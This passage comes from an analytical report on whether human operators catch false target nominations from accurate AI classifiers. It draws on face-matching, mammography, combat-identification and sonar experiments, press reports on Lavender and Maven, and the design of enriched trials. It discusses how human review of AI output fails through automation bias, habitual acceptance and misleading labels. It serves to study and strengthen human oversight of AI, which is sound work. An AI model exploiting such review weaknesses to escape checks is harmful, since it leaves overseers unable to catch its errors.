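Mueller and colleagues' own experiments used 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches, and software that judged every pair correctly. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier images. They judged each pair unaided, then again with the software's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but no participant got every pair right, even though copying the software's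 answers would have given a perfect score.

People who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw the score, and the difference was already apparent in the first 40 pairs. A third group of 111 people, who had no software, were also more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw the score, and their criterion did not differ reliably from that of the verdict group. This suggests that a long run of matches produces the bias even without software, and that seeing the score reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because the third group had already seen each pair once and rated how similar the faces were.

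A score helps because it shows people which answers are doubtful. Participants who saw it changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the threshold and little when it was close, while those who saw only the verdict changed theirs by the same amount on every pair. But these participants never saw a mismatch that the software had labelled a match, the equivalent of a false nomination. If a classifier gave a field kitchen a score of 0.98 for "missile launcher", displaying the score would probably make the operator less likely to catch the error.

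Asking operators how much they trust AI may not identify the careless ones. Among the people who saw only the verdict, answers to a ten-question survey on trust in AI were unrelated to how far people followed the software (a correlation of −0.04). People who were better at matching faces unaided made somewhat better use of the software.

### Computer marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain a cancer. Melina Kunar and colleagues at the University of Warwick have studied its effects by asking volunteers without medical training to look for cancers digitally inserted into normal mammograms. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) used a red box on the image as the software's mark, while *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) used a text message beside the image.

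A mark means the proposed answer is cancer, and no mark means the proposed answer is no cancer. The numbers of images of each type show that these two answers were wrong at very different rates.

| Experiment | Images with cancer | Marks that were wrong | Unmarked images that had a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunar and Watson, frequent cancers | 50% | 43% (45 of 105) | 21% (20 of 95) |
| Kunar and Watson, rare cancers | 10% | 80% (245 of 305) | 3% (20 of 695) |
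| Patterson and Kunar | 10% | 82% (90 of 110) | 5% (10 of 190) |

(In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, "unmarked" includes images with a message that no cancer was present or likely.)

The last column is the relevant one for a confirming operator working with a good classifier, who also checks an answer that is right about 95% of the time or more. Kunar and her co-authors found that people missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to mark than of those it had marked correctly. They call this *over-reliance*.

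In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, 18% of marked images and 5% of unmarked ones contained a cancer, so a sensible reader would demand more evidence before reporting a cancer in an unmarked image. To make the fewest errors, an observer with d′ = 2 should set the criterion about 0.7 higher for unmarked images, and would then miss a larger share of the cancers in them. A higher miss rate in unmarked images is therefore not enough to show that people depend on the software too much. That requires a comparison with people who never had it, which earlier experiments by Kunar and by Drew and colleagues made. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people using it missed more cancers than people who had worked without it throughout.

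At the other extreme, about four in five marks were wrong when cancers were rare, yet people reported more non-existent cancers when a mark appeared. In the sparsest scene worked out earlier, about half of nominations are false, and an operator might likewise accept some of the false ones because of the label.

Automated explosives detectors, which Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger studied with airport screeners in 2020, can produce an even more lopsided mix of true and false alarms. If one bag in a million contained a bomb and a detector wrongly flagged one harmless bag in 20, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for every bomb. Screeners who resolve such alarms learn that nearly all of them are false, whereas operators with a good classifier learn to expect correct nominations. Evidence that screeners dismiss alarms would therefore be a poor guide to how readily operators reject nominations.

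### Warnings and wording

Kunar and Watson tested whether a warning would make people less dependent on the marks. In their first experiment, half of the images contained a mass, either cancerous or benign, and telling people that the marks could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. In the second, half of the images contained a cancer, and a stronger warning, which told people that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them, reduced false alarms. It also reduced misses when the mark was in the wrong place. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

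Kunar and Watson conclude that a warning is not enough to counter the high miss rates that rarity produces. They may be right, but they had only weak evidence that the warning reduced misses even when cancers were frequent. They calculated that the data were only about twice as likely if the warning helped as if it didn't, so the apparent difference between frequent and rare cancers could be chance. The advice to ignore the software would also be useless to a confirming operator, whose job is to judge what the software has nominated.

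The two experiments with the stronger message come closest to varying a machine's error rate. In the experiment with rarer cancers, 3% of unmarked images had a cancer, compared with 21% in the other. But that experiment also had nearly double the share of wrong marks, a session of 1,000 images instead of 200, and different participants. Any of these differences could explain a difference in misses between the experiments.

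Patterson and Kunar compared four ways of presenting the software's answer, with 36 to 39 people for each. The message on suspicious images was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). In two of the four versions, the other images also carried a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". People missed more cancers when every image carried a message. They missed the fewest when only suspicious images did and the message was definite, with no reliable difference in false alarms.

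This suggests that an explicit all-clear discourages people from looking further more than no message does. A nomination always comes with an explicit label, so an operator is in the less favourable position. The size of the difference is doubtful, though, because people who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the cancers with that message than of those without it. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this reversal, and it exaggerates how much people's dependence on the software differed between marking some images and marking all of them.

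Showing the answer later may work better than rewording it. In experiments that Kunar published in 2022, people missed fewer cancers if the computer's marks appeared only after they had examined the mammogram themselves. A targeting system could similarly show the operator the object first and reveal the classifier's label only after the operator has said what the object is. That would take more time for each nomination, and an operator who knows that software nominated every object on the screen would still expect a target.

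### Reviewing the output of newer AI systems

People can defer to a machine before they have any experience of its reliability. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score that was always wrong. According to Silicon Canals, there were 1,339 teachers, the work was worth eight points but had a score of five, and everything needed to spot the mistake was on the screen. Some teachers believed a colleague had given the score, and others believed an AI had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from the correct one.

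The remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label when the score was too harsh, but the label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient. The 22% is a relative increase in the size of the error, not the share of teachers who let a wrong score stand. Every score was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how the rarity of wrong scores affects correction.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the difference to teachers' belief that the AI behind a harsh score was capable and responsible. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Young, technically confident soldiers may also seem the natural choice to operate a targeting system, but a result about marking schoolwork may not apply to them.

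Warnings have had some success in getting people to reject wrong AI advice. In the first of three experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a fictitious AI. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong recommendations than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. Kim and Song earlier found no such difference between the two wordings in a less medical task. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked alone. The experiments again varied what people read about the errors, not how often they occurred.

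The AI in these experiments repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, as a classifier that confuses cranes with launchers would. In a 2023 study, Vicente and Matute had found that people kept making this kind of AI's mistake after they stopped using the AI, although the task was easy to do well without help. An operator who has accepted many cranes as launchers might come to believe that launchers look like that. If so, d′ for this kind of false nomination would fall with use, and a trial with operators new to the system would not reveal the decline.

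Reviewers miss some errors because they don't know the right answer either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, on questions about science, long documents and deception, among other things. The model was wrong on 31% of the questions, and the majority of the people were right on less than a third of those (8.9% of all questions). Even if the group had known exactly when to overrule the model, it would have left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

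Xu and colleagues then chose questions on which the model was least confident, where it was wrong 62% of the time, and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, but mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could be due to chance. Across the full set of questions, the model's confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so showing it would have done little to help people spot the mistakes. A developer would need to check that false nominations receive lower confidence scores before relying on those scores to alert operators.

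Experts don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the probability of disease. The AI had no single error rate because it gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, but its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It raised their accuracy when the predictions were confident but lowered it when they were uncertain.

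The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight. They also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. An operator confirming a nomination could easily make this second mistake. Suppose 2% of nominations are false, so the odds that any one is true are 49 to 1. The operator sees an outline in the picture that would normally multiply the odds of a launcher by five. An operator who treats the outline as new evidence raises the odds to 245 to 1 and puts the chance that the nomination is false at 0.4%. But if the classifier responded to exactly that outline, the operator has learned nothing new, and the chance is still 2%.

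The radiologists did become more accurate when they were given information the AI lacked, such as the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results. The equivalent for an operator might be a report of which units are in the area, or footage of what the vehicle was doing an hour earlier. A closer look at the image the classifier has already analysed would probably add less.

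## Combat identification experiments and what carries over to target confirmation

Matching a face to a passport takes much the same judgement as confirming a target, but a match doesn't lead to the use of force. *Combat identification* is the military term for telling friends, enemies and neutral people apart before using a weapon. Researchers mostly study it to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. When a participant in one of their experiments shoots a friend, the error is equivalent to accepting a false nomination, because in both cases someone uses force based on a wrong identification.

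### Shooting friends when most people are enemies

*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people shoot a larger share of friends when friends are rare. In the first experiment, students with infrared guns cleared nine zones on one floor of a building. In each zone, a research assistant playing a friend or a foe pointed a gun at them. Only the foes wore hats.

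The second experiment allowed more control. *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013) had first reported it two years earlier. Students stood in a hallway, and every four seconds a masked assistant stepped into a doorway 5.8 metres away for about a second and a half. A cap worn backwards meant a foe. The same students did a computer version in which they pulled the trigger for some digits and held fire for others.

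| Task | Friends shot, 11% foes | Friends shot, 50% foes | Friends shot, 89% foes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing rooms (7 students) | 3.6% | 4.8% | 23.5% |
| Watching a doorway (13 students) | 1.2% | not tested | 32.7% |
| Digits on a screen (same 13 students) | 0.3% | not tested | 55.4% |

If foes stand for true nominations and friends for false ones, the students in the doorway task caught 67% of false nominations when 11% of nominations were false, and 99% when 89% were. They could tell the caps apart easily, since they made hardly any errors when friends were common.

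Wilson and colleagues attribute the errors to a habit of firing. After a run of foes, they argue, students start to fire as soon as anyone appears and sometimes can't stop in time when it is a friend. Students did fire sooner when foes were common, after 1.11 seconds on average rather than 1.25, and those who fired faster tended to shoot more friends (a correlation of −0.64). Students in the first experiment also said they were more focused when foes were common, which is evidence against the rival explanation that their minds wandered, although only six of them answered the questions.

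For the doorway task, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 4.5 when foes were rare and 3.0 when foes were common. This difference suggests that more than the criterion changed, because a shift in criterion alone would leave d′ unchanged. The values are rough, since they come from group averages and from error rates close to zero, but a lower d′ when foes were common would be expected if people sometimes fired at a figure they could have recognised as a friend.

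In the first experiment, each student met only four friends in the condition with 89% foes, so one mistake changed that student's error rate by 25 percentage points. The second gives firmer evidence, with about 20 friends per student, but its participants were also civilians with little experience of firearms, and they had to act within a second or two. Soldiers might do better, but Wilson and colleagues point out that they might also do worse, because practice makes the response faster, and people in an earlier study made more errors of this kind after practising a similar computer task.

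*Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't-shoot errors* (2021) analysed military training simulations and reported that the ratio of hostile to non-hostile people helped predict whether a trainee would shoot someone by mistake. *Heart rate of fire* included at least one hostile actor in 25 of its 32 video scenarios, partly to build up a strong tendency to fire. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2009) argue that training must counter soldiers' expectations as well as teach them to recognise vehicles and uniforms.

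### Identification aids that make mistakes

None of those students had a machine to identify targets for them. In 2001, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed college students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every accuracy level, students were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong than to overrule it when it was right. Over-reliance evidently doesn't require a highly accurate aid, but even the most accurate one here was wrong about one time in ten.

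Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid that identifies friends by a transponder signal. If it receives no signal, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. The researchers varied how reliable the "unknown" response was and told half of the participants its reliability. Those participants adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability themselves.

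That is an argument for telling confirming operators the false-nomination rate, but telling them would not necessarily raise the catch rate. An operator who learns that only 1% of nominations are false and responds sensibly will accept more nominations. The figure would also go out of date as the operator moved from one scene to another.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports a live-fire study in which 12 military police soldiers shot at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their view. An identification aid on the rifle was either always right or right 60% of the time. Its reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the size of this effect depended on how well they could see. Neither reliability nor visibility had a detectable effect on how many enemy targets they failed to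 shoot. The study was small, and it did not test reliability levels between 60% and 100%, the range that matters for a good classifier.

Two Canadian experiments show what can happen when an aid that people have found useful goes wrong. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 volunteers guard a simulated checkpoint. Figures walked past one at a time, and the volunteers were to shoot only enemies, who could be recognised by weapon, uniform, gait and whether the rifle was raised. They did this under three conditions: without help, with a light on the rifle that turned blue for a friend, and with a handheld map that marked friends with blue dots. Both devices led them to shoot fewer friends and more enemies, and neither device was reliably better.

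In the second experiment, with another 24 volunteers, the map sometimes ran ten seconds late, so a friend who had moved would have no dot beside him and would look like a non-friend. People shot considerably more friends when the map was late, although the uniform and weapon were as visible as before. Their sensitivity showed no reliable change, but their criterion moved towards firing. Telling them about the delay made no reliable difference, though they always did a block without the warning first, so this was not a clean test of the warning.

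This resembles what a wrong label could do to a confirming operator. The experiment did not test the effect of rarity, though. Each path had one friend and one enemy, so about half of the figures were always friends.

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a virtual reality experiment that tested 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed the results of 29. A virtual soldier walked towards the participant, who judged from the camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. A box always surrounded the virtual soldier. In two of the three blocks, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed a machine's estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as he approached.

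With only the box, the soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy". Among clearly patterned targets that started far away, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the row of dots, 33% of their "enemy" answers for these targets were wrong, about the same as for "friendly" answers. The caution seems to have disappeared, though the estimates are imprecise (the ranges around 18% and 33% overlap). The soldiers remained cautious about targets that started closer. Gardony and colleagues conclude that the soldiers trusted the machine more when they could see less.

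For an operator confirming targets, this suggests that a label does most harm when the imagery is poor, which is also when the operator is least likely to notice an error independently. Trained soldiers started out reluctant to call someone an enemy, but a threat estimate on the screen removed that reluctance for distant targets, even though the display showed how uncertain the estimate was.

Newer work still uses frequent errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the United States Military Academy with the general public on ten aircraft identifications. Participants first classify each aircraft from its wings and tail, then see advice from what they believe is an AI or a human analyst, and can revise their answer. Four of the eight kinds of advice are wrong, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a machine that is almost always right.

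### Naval operators accepting and rejecting a machine's cues

The closest published match to target confirmation is a study of the search for threats on the sea floor. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested active-duty personnel whose job training covered this task, and analysed data from 36 of them. The operators scrolled through sonar images in which software had circled possible targets, and pressed "accept" or "reject" for each circle.

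Each operator did the task four times, three of them with the software, during about 24 hours without sleep. The table shows the published results converted to catch rates and wrongful-rejection rates.

| Session with software | False cues rejected | True cues rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First day, 07:00 or 18:00 | 73% | 22% |
| 00:30 | 79% | 17% |
| 07:00 the next day | 77% | 19% |

Trained operators who knew what they were looking for and had up to three hours to find it accepted more than one in five of the machine's false cues. The software did not help them find more targets either, as they found 79% of the main type both with and without it.

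These rates correspond to a d′ between 1.4 and 1.7 and a criterion of about 0.1, very close to neutral. If false cues had been very rare, we would expect a higher criterion. Smith and colleagues withhold the software's error rates for security reasons, but other details imply a minimum share of false cues. Each set of images contained only five targets of the kind the software was meant to circle, so an operator could see at most five true cues in a session. A single false cue would therefore have been at least one in six, or 17%.

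The catch rate of about 75% therefore comes from a setting where false cues were fairly common. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion would accept 23% of false nominations. If 2% of nominations were false and the operator moved halfway to the criterion that minimizes errors at that rate, the share accepted would rise to 71%. These figures are calculated, not observed, and people may shift less, but the sonar catch rate can't be assumed to hold when false nominations are rarer.

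Fatigue did not reliably change how many false cues the operators accepted, but it made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.1 on the first day to 2.5 the next morning, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. A system that sent low-confidence acceptances to a second person would therefore work less well late in a long shift.

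### What reports from current wars can and cannot establish

Armed forces already act on machine nominations, and press reports contain some figures for how accurate the machines are and how fast people review their output.

The best-known figures concern Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported claims by unnamed intelligence officers that about 10% of Lavender's nominations were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a nomination before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Later articles, such as Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, repeat the 10% as fact. Even if it is right, it estimates how often the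 software was wrong, not how many wrong nominations the officers rejected. Lavender also selected people from intelligence records, so its reviewers were not comparing a label with a picture of a vehicle.

Tech Brew reports that in US military testing as of 2024, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. These figures depend on which objects and images the testers chose, and they may no longer describe the current software. Because the machine and the analysts worked separately, the figures also don't measure how often an analyst using Maven would notice its mistakes.

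Figures for speed are easier to find. Katrina Manson, the reporter who described the "accept, accept, accept" targeter mentioned earlier, says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. According to GZERO Media, the US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, while Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that, after three weeks of the war with Iran, US forces had settled into striking 300 to 500 targets a day. It also reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on the system's performance.

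A daily total is not enough to work out how long anyone looked at each target, because that also depends on how many people were looking. Checking 5,000 nominations for 30 seconds each takes about 42 hours, which six people could do in a seven-hour shift. Checking each one for ten minutes would take more than 800 hours.

In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* on 31 March 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to prepare about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product. He was also talking about planning, so others may have reviewed the targets afterwards.

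Critics doubt that the reviews are thorough. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House warning that they may rely too much on the system. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports similar warnings from a hearing in Washington on 16 September. These are informed worries about how people behave under pressure rather than measurements, though the experiments give them some support.

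Known disasters don't provide a rate either. A US cruise missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Democracy Now! said a month later that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role, and the Arms Control Association calls the role of AI unclear. If a false nomination did lead to the strike, it would prove that a review can fail but not show how many other false nominations reviewers had caught.

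Shabibi (2026) studied a whole campaign instead. *Maven's dawn*, which the Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the US military introduced Maven. It found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which counts against claims that AI has made strikes safer. But civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order, where, and under what rules, so a rise in deaths cannot show whether operators became worse at catching errors.

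None of these accounts gives a measured catch rate. No published study has been found in which trained operators confirmed or rejected a machine's nominations at a known false-nomination rate of a few per cent or less. The sonar operators were trained, but at least 17% of their cues were false. Radiologists have worked with cancers at about 1%, but they were searching whole mammograms. In shooting drills, even the less frequent case is usually common. *Examining cognition in action* describes a drill with 25 people to shoot and five to spare. Armed forces may have run suitable trials and kept the results secret, as the US Navy did with the error rates of its sonar software.

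### From search to confirmation

Forecasts of how often operators will catch a very accurate classifier's false nominations therefore have to be based on results from other tasks, mainly visual search, and adjusted for how target confirmation differs. Some of these adjustments raise the expected catch rate and others lower it.

**The classifier has already located the object.** This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, because it removes the misses that eye-tracking studies traced to people never looking at the target. But rarity also affected the drivers who watched road clips of fixed length, and it affected the students who watched a doorway even though they knew exactly where the next person would appear. The box marking the object can also draw attention away from the area around it. Gardony and colleagues cite earlier findings that imperfect recognition aids can narrow users' attention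 and make them less aware of their surroundings. This matters when the evidence against a label lies outside the box, such as market stalls around a supposed launcher.

A false nomination may look very much like a target. This probably lowers the operator's d′ and so causes more misses at any false-nomination rate. In theory it also makes rarity more harmful, because an operator with weak evidence has more reason to rely on what is usually true. The next table shows the share of false nominations an operator would accept with a criterion halfway between the neutral one and the one that minimizes errors.

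| Operator's sensitivity | Accepted when 50% are false | Accepted when 2% are false |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3 | 7% | 20% |
| d′ = 2 | 16% | 49% |
| d′ = 1 | 31% | 93% |

Experiments offer only loose support for this pattern. Papesh considers the effect of rarity far stronger for matching unfamiliar faces, a difficult task, than for search. But image type did not reliably explain differences between the pooled search experiments. The direction seems right, but nobody has measured the size of the effect for objects that fooled a classifier.

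**The operator reads the label before inspecting the object.** Experiments with faulty aids clearly showed that wrong labels cause errors. It is less certain that labels make the rarity of false nominations more harmful, since that requires people to rely on a label more as it proves right more often. Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that people do, while those of Manzey and colleagues suggest that they don't, at least within one session. On balance, labels probably do make rarity more harmful, especially when the image is poor.

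**Accepting is the habitual response.** The shooting experiments are the best evidence for this, and they show a strong effect that depends on pace. In the digit task, with a decision about every 1.2 seconds, students fired wrongly on 55% of the rare occasions when they should have held back. In the doorway task, with four seconds between appearances, they fired wrongly on 33%. The two tasks differed in other ways, so pace may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who clears a queue with one click per nomination is at much greater risk of accepting a false nomination out of habit than one who has to zoom in, open a second image and type a reason.

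Slips are also the easiest errors to correct. A soldier can't take back a shot, but an operator may have minutes or hours between accepting a nomination and the strike. Being able to correct their answers helped Fleck and Mitroff's observers, so it could help confirming operators too.

Operators seldom learn whether their decisions were right. Laboratory experiments suggest that this lack of feedback should weaken the low-prevalence effect and might occasionally reverse it, through prevalence-induced concept change. This applies more to deliberate judgements than to habits. Wilson and colleagues gave students no feedback until the end, and the students still shot many more friends when friends were rare. The prediction also assumes that operators hear nothing about outcomes. If they heard only about valid nominations they had wrongly rejected, the low-prevalence effect would probably be stronger.

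Missing a false nomination can kill civilians. An operator who takes this seriously should demand less evidence before rejecting a nomination, which would offset some of the effect of rarity. Participants in combat identification experiments showed signs of such caution. The soldiers in virtual reality were slow to answer "enemy", and volunteers in pilot studies for the Canadian experiments worried so much about shooting friends that Bryant and Smith considered them overly cautious.

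Bryant and Smith responded by telling later volunteers that enemy fighters were on their way to attack an orphanage and had to be stopped, which shows how easily a mission can encourage shooting instead. A confirming operator could get a similar briefing about missile launchers, and wrongly rejecting a target would then also seem to put lives at risk. Personal danger may have the same effect. Wilson and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Debra Patton in which people in a simulated battle shot more people on their own side when a belt gave them electric shocks to represent enemy fire. A soldier confirming a drone's nominations with a squad under fire faces that danger, unlike an analyst in a distant headquarters. High stakes should therefore weaken the low-prevalence effect only where the operator fears killing the wrong people more than letting a real target go.

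## Setting the frequency of false nominations in a trial

No published study gives the catch rate for a very accurate classifier, so an army that wants to know it will have to run its own trial. The tester shows operators a series of nominations, some of which the tester knows are false, and counts how many of the false ones they reject. The tester must also choose how often false nominations appear, and making them common shortens the trial considerably. If 2% are false, an operator must judge 1,000 nominations to see 20 false ones, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. If half are false, the operator needs to judge only 40, which takes 20 minutes.

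An *enriched trial* of this kind can't be relied on if operators behave differently when false nominations are common. If operators miss 7% of false nominations in a trial where half are false, we would expect them to accept 1.4 of the 20 false nominations among 1,000 in use. But if they miss 30% when false nominations are rare, they will accept 6. Both miss rates come from the 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated bags for tools, so they illustrate how large the error could be but do not predict any operator's performance.

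Operators who see many false nominations become more willing to reject nominations, so a trial enriched with false ones probably tends to overstate how often operators reject true ones. A commander could wrongly conclude from such a trial both that operators catch nearly every mistake and that they block too many real targets.

### What added targets do to the people searching

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and other colleagues used this distortion as a remedy. Observers practised on 300 simulated bags, half of them containing a weapon, then searched 1,000 bags at a prevalence of 2% without feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags among these, in which half the bags had a weapon and observers learned whether each answer was right. Observers missed no larger a share of weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common.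 They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly kept their criterion where it would be if weapons were common.

Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners in 2013 with five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, only the fourth set contained many threats, and the screeners' better detection carried over to the fifth, where threats were scarce again. A tester who puts a block with frequent false nominations before a realistic block could therefore measure the after-effect of the first block. That effect may last only a few dozen trials, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, whose experiments spread added targets through the whole session partly for this reason.

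*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared targets shown in a burst with targets scattered through a block. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped students find more of the other Ts. It made no reliable difference whether the added displays came in one burst or were scattered through the block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

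In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the added targets were the same letter, however, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Similarly, in Wolfe's 2007 experiments, showing a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help observers find a gun that appeared on 1%. Adding one kind of false nomination to a trial may therefore raise the catch rate for that kind alone.

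In a third experiment, which used eye tracking, students missed 32% of targets without the added displays and 24% with them. Most of the difference was in targets they never looked at, which fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of all targets. The share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably (about 14% and 12%). This counts against the idea that enrichment would greatly inflate a confirming operator's catch rate, since that operator is already looking at the object and can only fail to recognise it. But a T is easy to tell from an L once seen, so a change in criterion could have had little effect on recognition in this task.

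### The rate people experience, including the feedback

A medical labelling experiment that involved no search gives stronger reason for concern. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 users of a crowdsourcing app judged whether single white blood cells were cancerous "blasts". They received feedback on a third of the images. Blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback, and either 20% or 50% of those with feedback, depending on the user.

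When blasts made up 20% of both the images with feedback and those without, users missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, users missed fewer blasts in the images without feedback and raised more false alarms, although blasts still made up 20% of those images. Frequency alone may explain part of the change, because the added blasts in the feedback images raised the share of blasts across all images from 20% to 30%.

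Mixing in extra, unscored false nominations, with feedback, to hold operators' attention would probably change the scores, even if the scored nominations included false ones at a realistic rate. Operators respond to all the nominations they see, not only the scored ones.

In their fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues tried to separate frequency from feedback by giving only some students feedback on the added displays. The added displays helped both groups find the letter that appeared in most of them. Students with feedback were more accurate overall, but feedback did not reliably change the size of the benefit. Becker and colleagues conclude that added targets work mainly by changing how common people think targets are. Feedback may help by revealing the roughly 30% of added targets that people miss, which would otherwise not affect that impression.

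People's beliefs about their own errors also affect their results. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching mammograms became too willing to report cancer after being told that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. In a second experiment that exaggerated both their misses and their false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. A supervisor who comments on operators' results between sessions of a trial could therefore change the results of the next session.

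Telling people that a test is enriched does not seem to cancel the effect. The observers in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* knew that the researchers had added targets, and why. The additions raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with the more realistic tumours, observers found more of them but raised almost three times as many false alarms, at a rate of about 20%. The comparison procedure had two people read every image, and only 13 or 14 people did the initial reading in each condition, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the added targets well. Still, the criterion moved in the direction expected from the other experiments.

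### Practice with a machine that fails

In these experiments, people looked for targets or judged cells without advice from a machine. When a machine does give advice, a few failures during training can matter as much as how often it fails in the test. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used the simulated life-support system from the experiments on wrong diagnoses. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid then failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

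| Failure of the aid in the later test | Students only told about failures | Students who had experienced failures |
|---|---|---|
| First unreported fault | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Second unreported fault | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |

Each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference on the first fault is too large to explain easily by chance. The difference had disappeared by the second fault, presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. In an enriched trial, every operator would learn that lesson in the first few minutes.

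What the students learned did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, and the groups barely differed. Students who caught the error had earlier checked 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked 49%.

Bahner and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. These students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

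A false nomination is more like a wrong diagnosis than an overlooked target, so training in which a classifier overlooks targets would probably do little to help operators reject wrong labels. Training with false nominations should help, and a trial of operators who have had it will measure a higher catch rate than operators without it would achieve. The higher rate is a flaw in the trial only if operators in the field have had different training.

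### Keeping the rate realistic throughout

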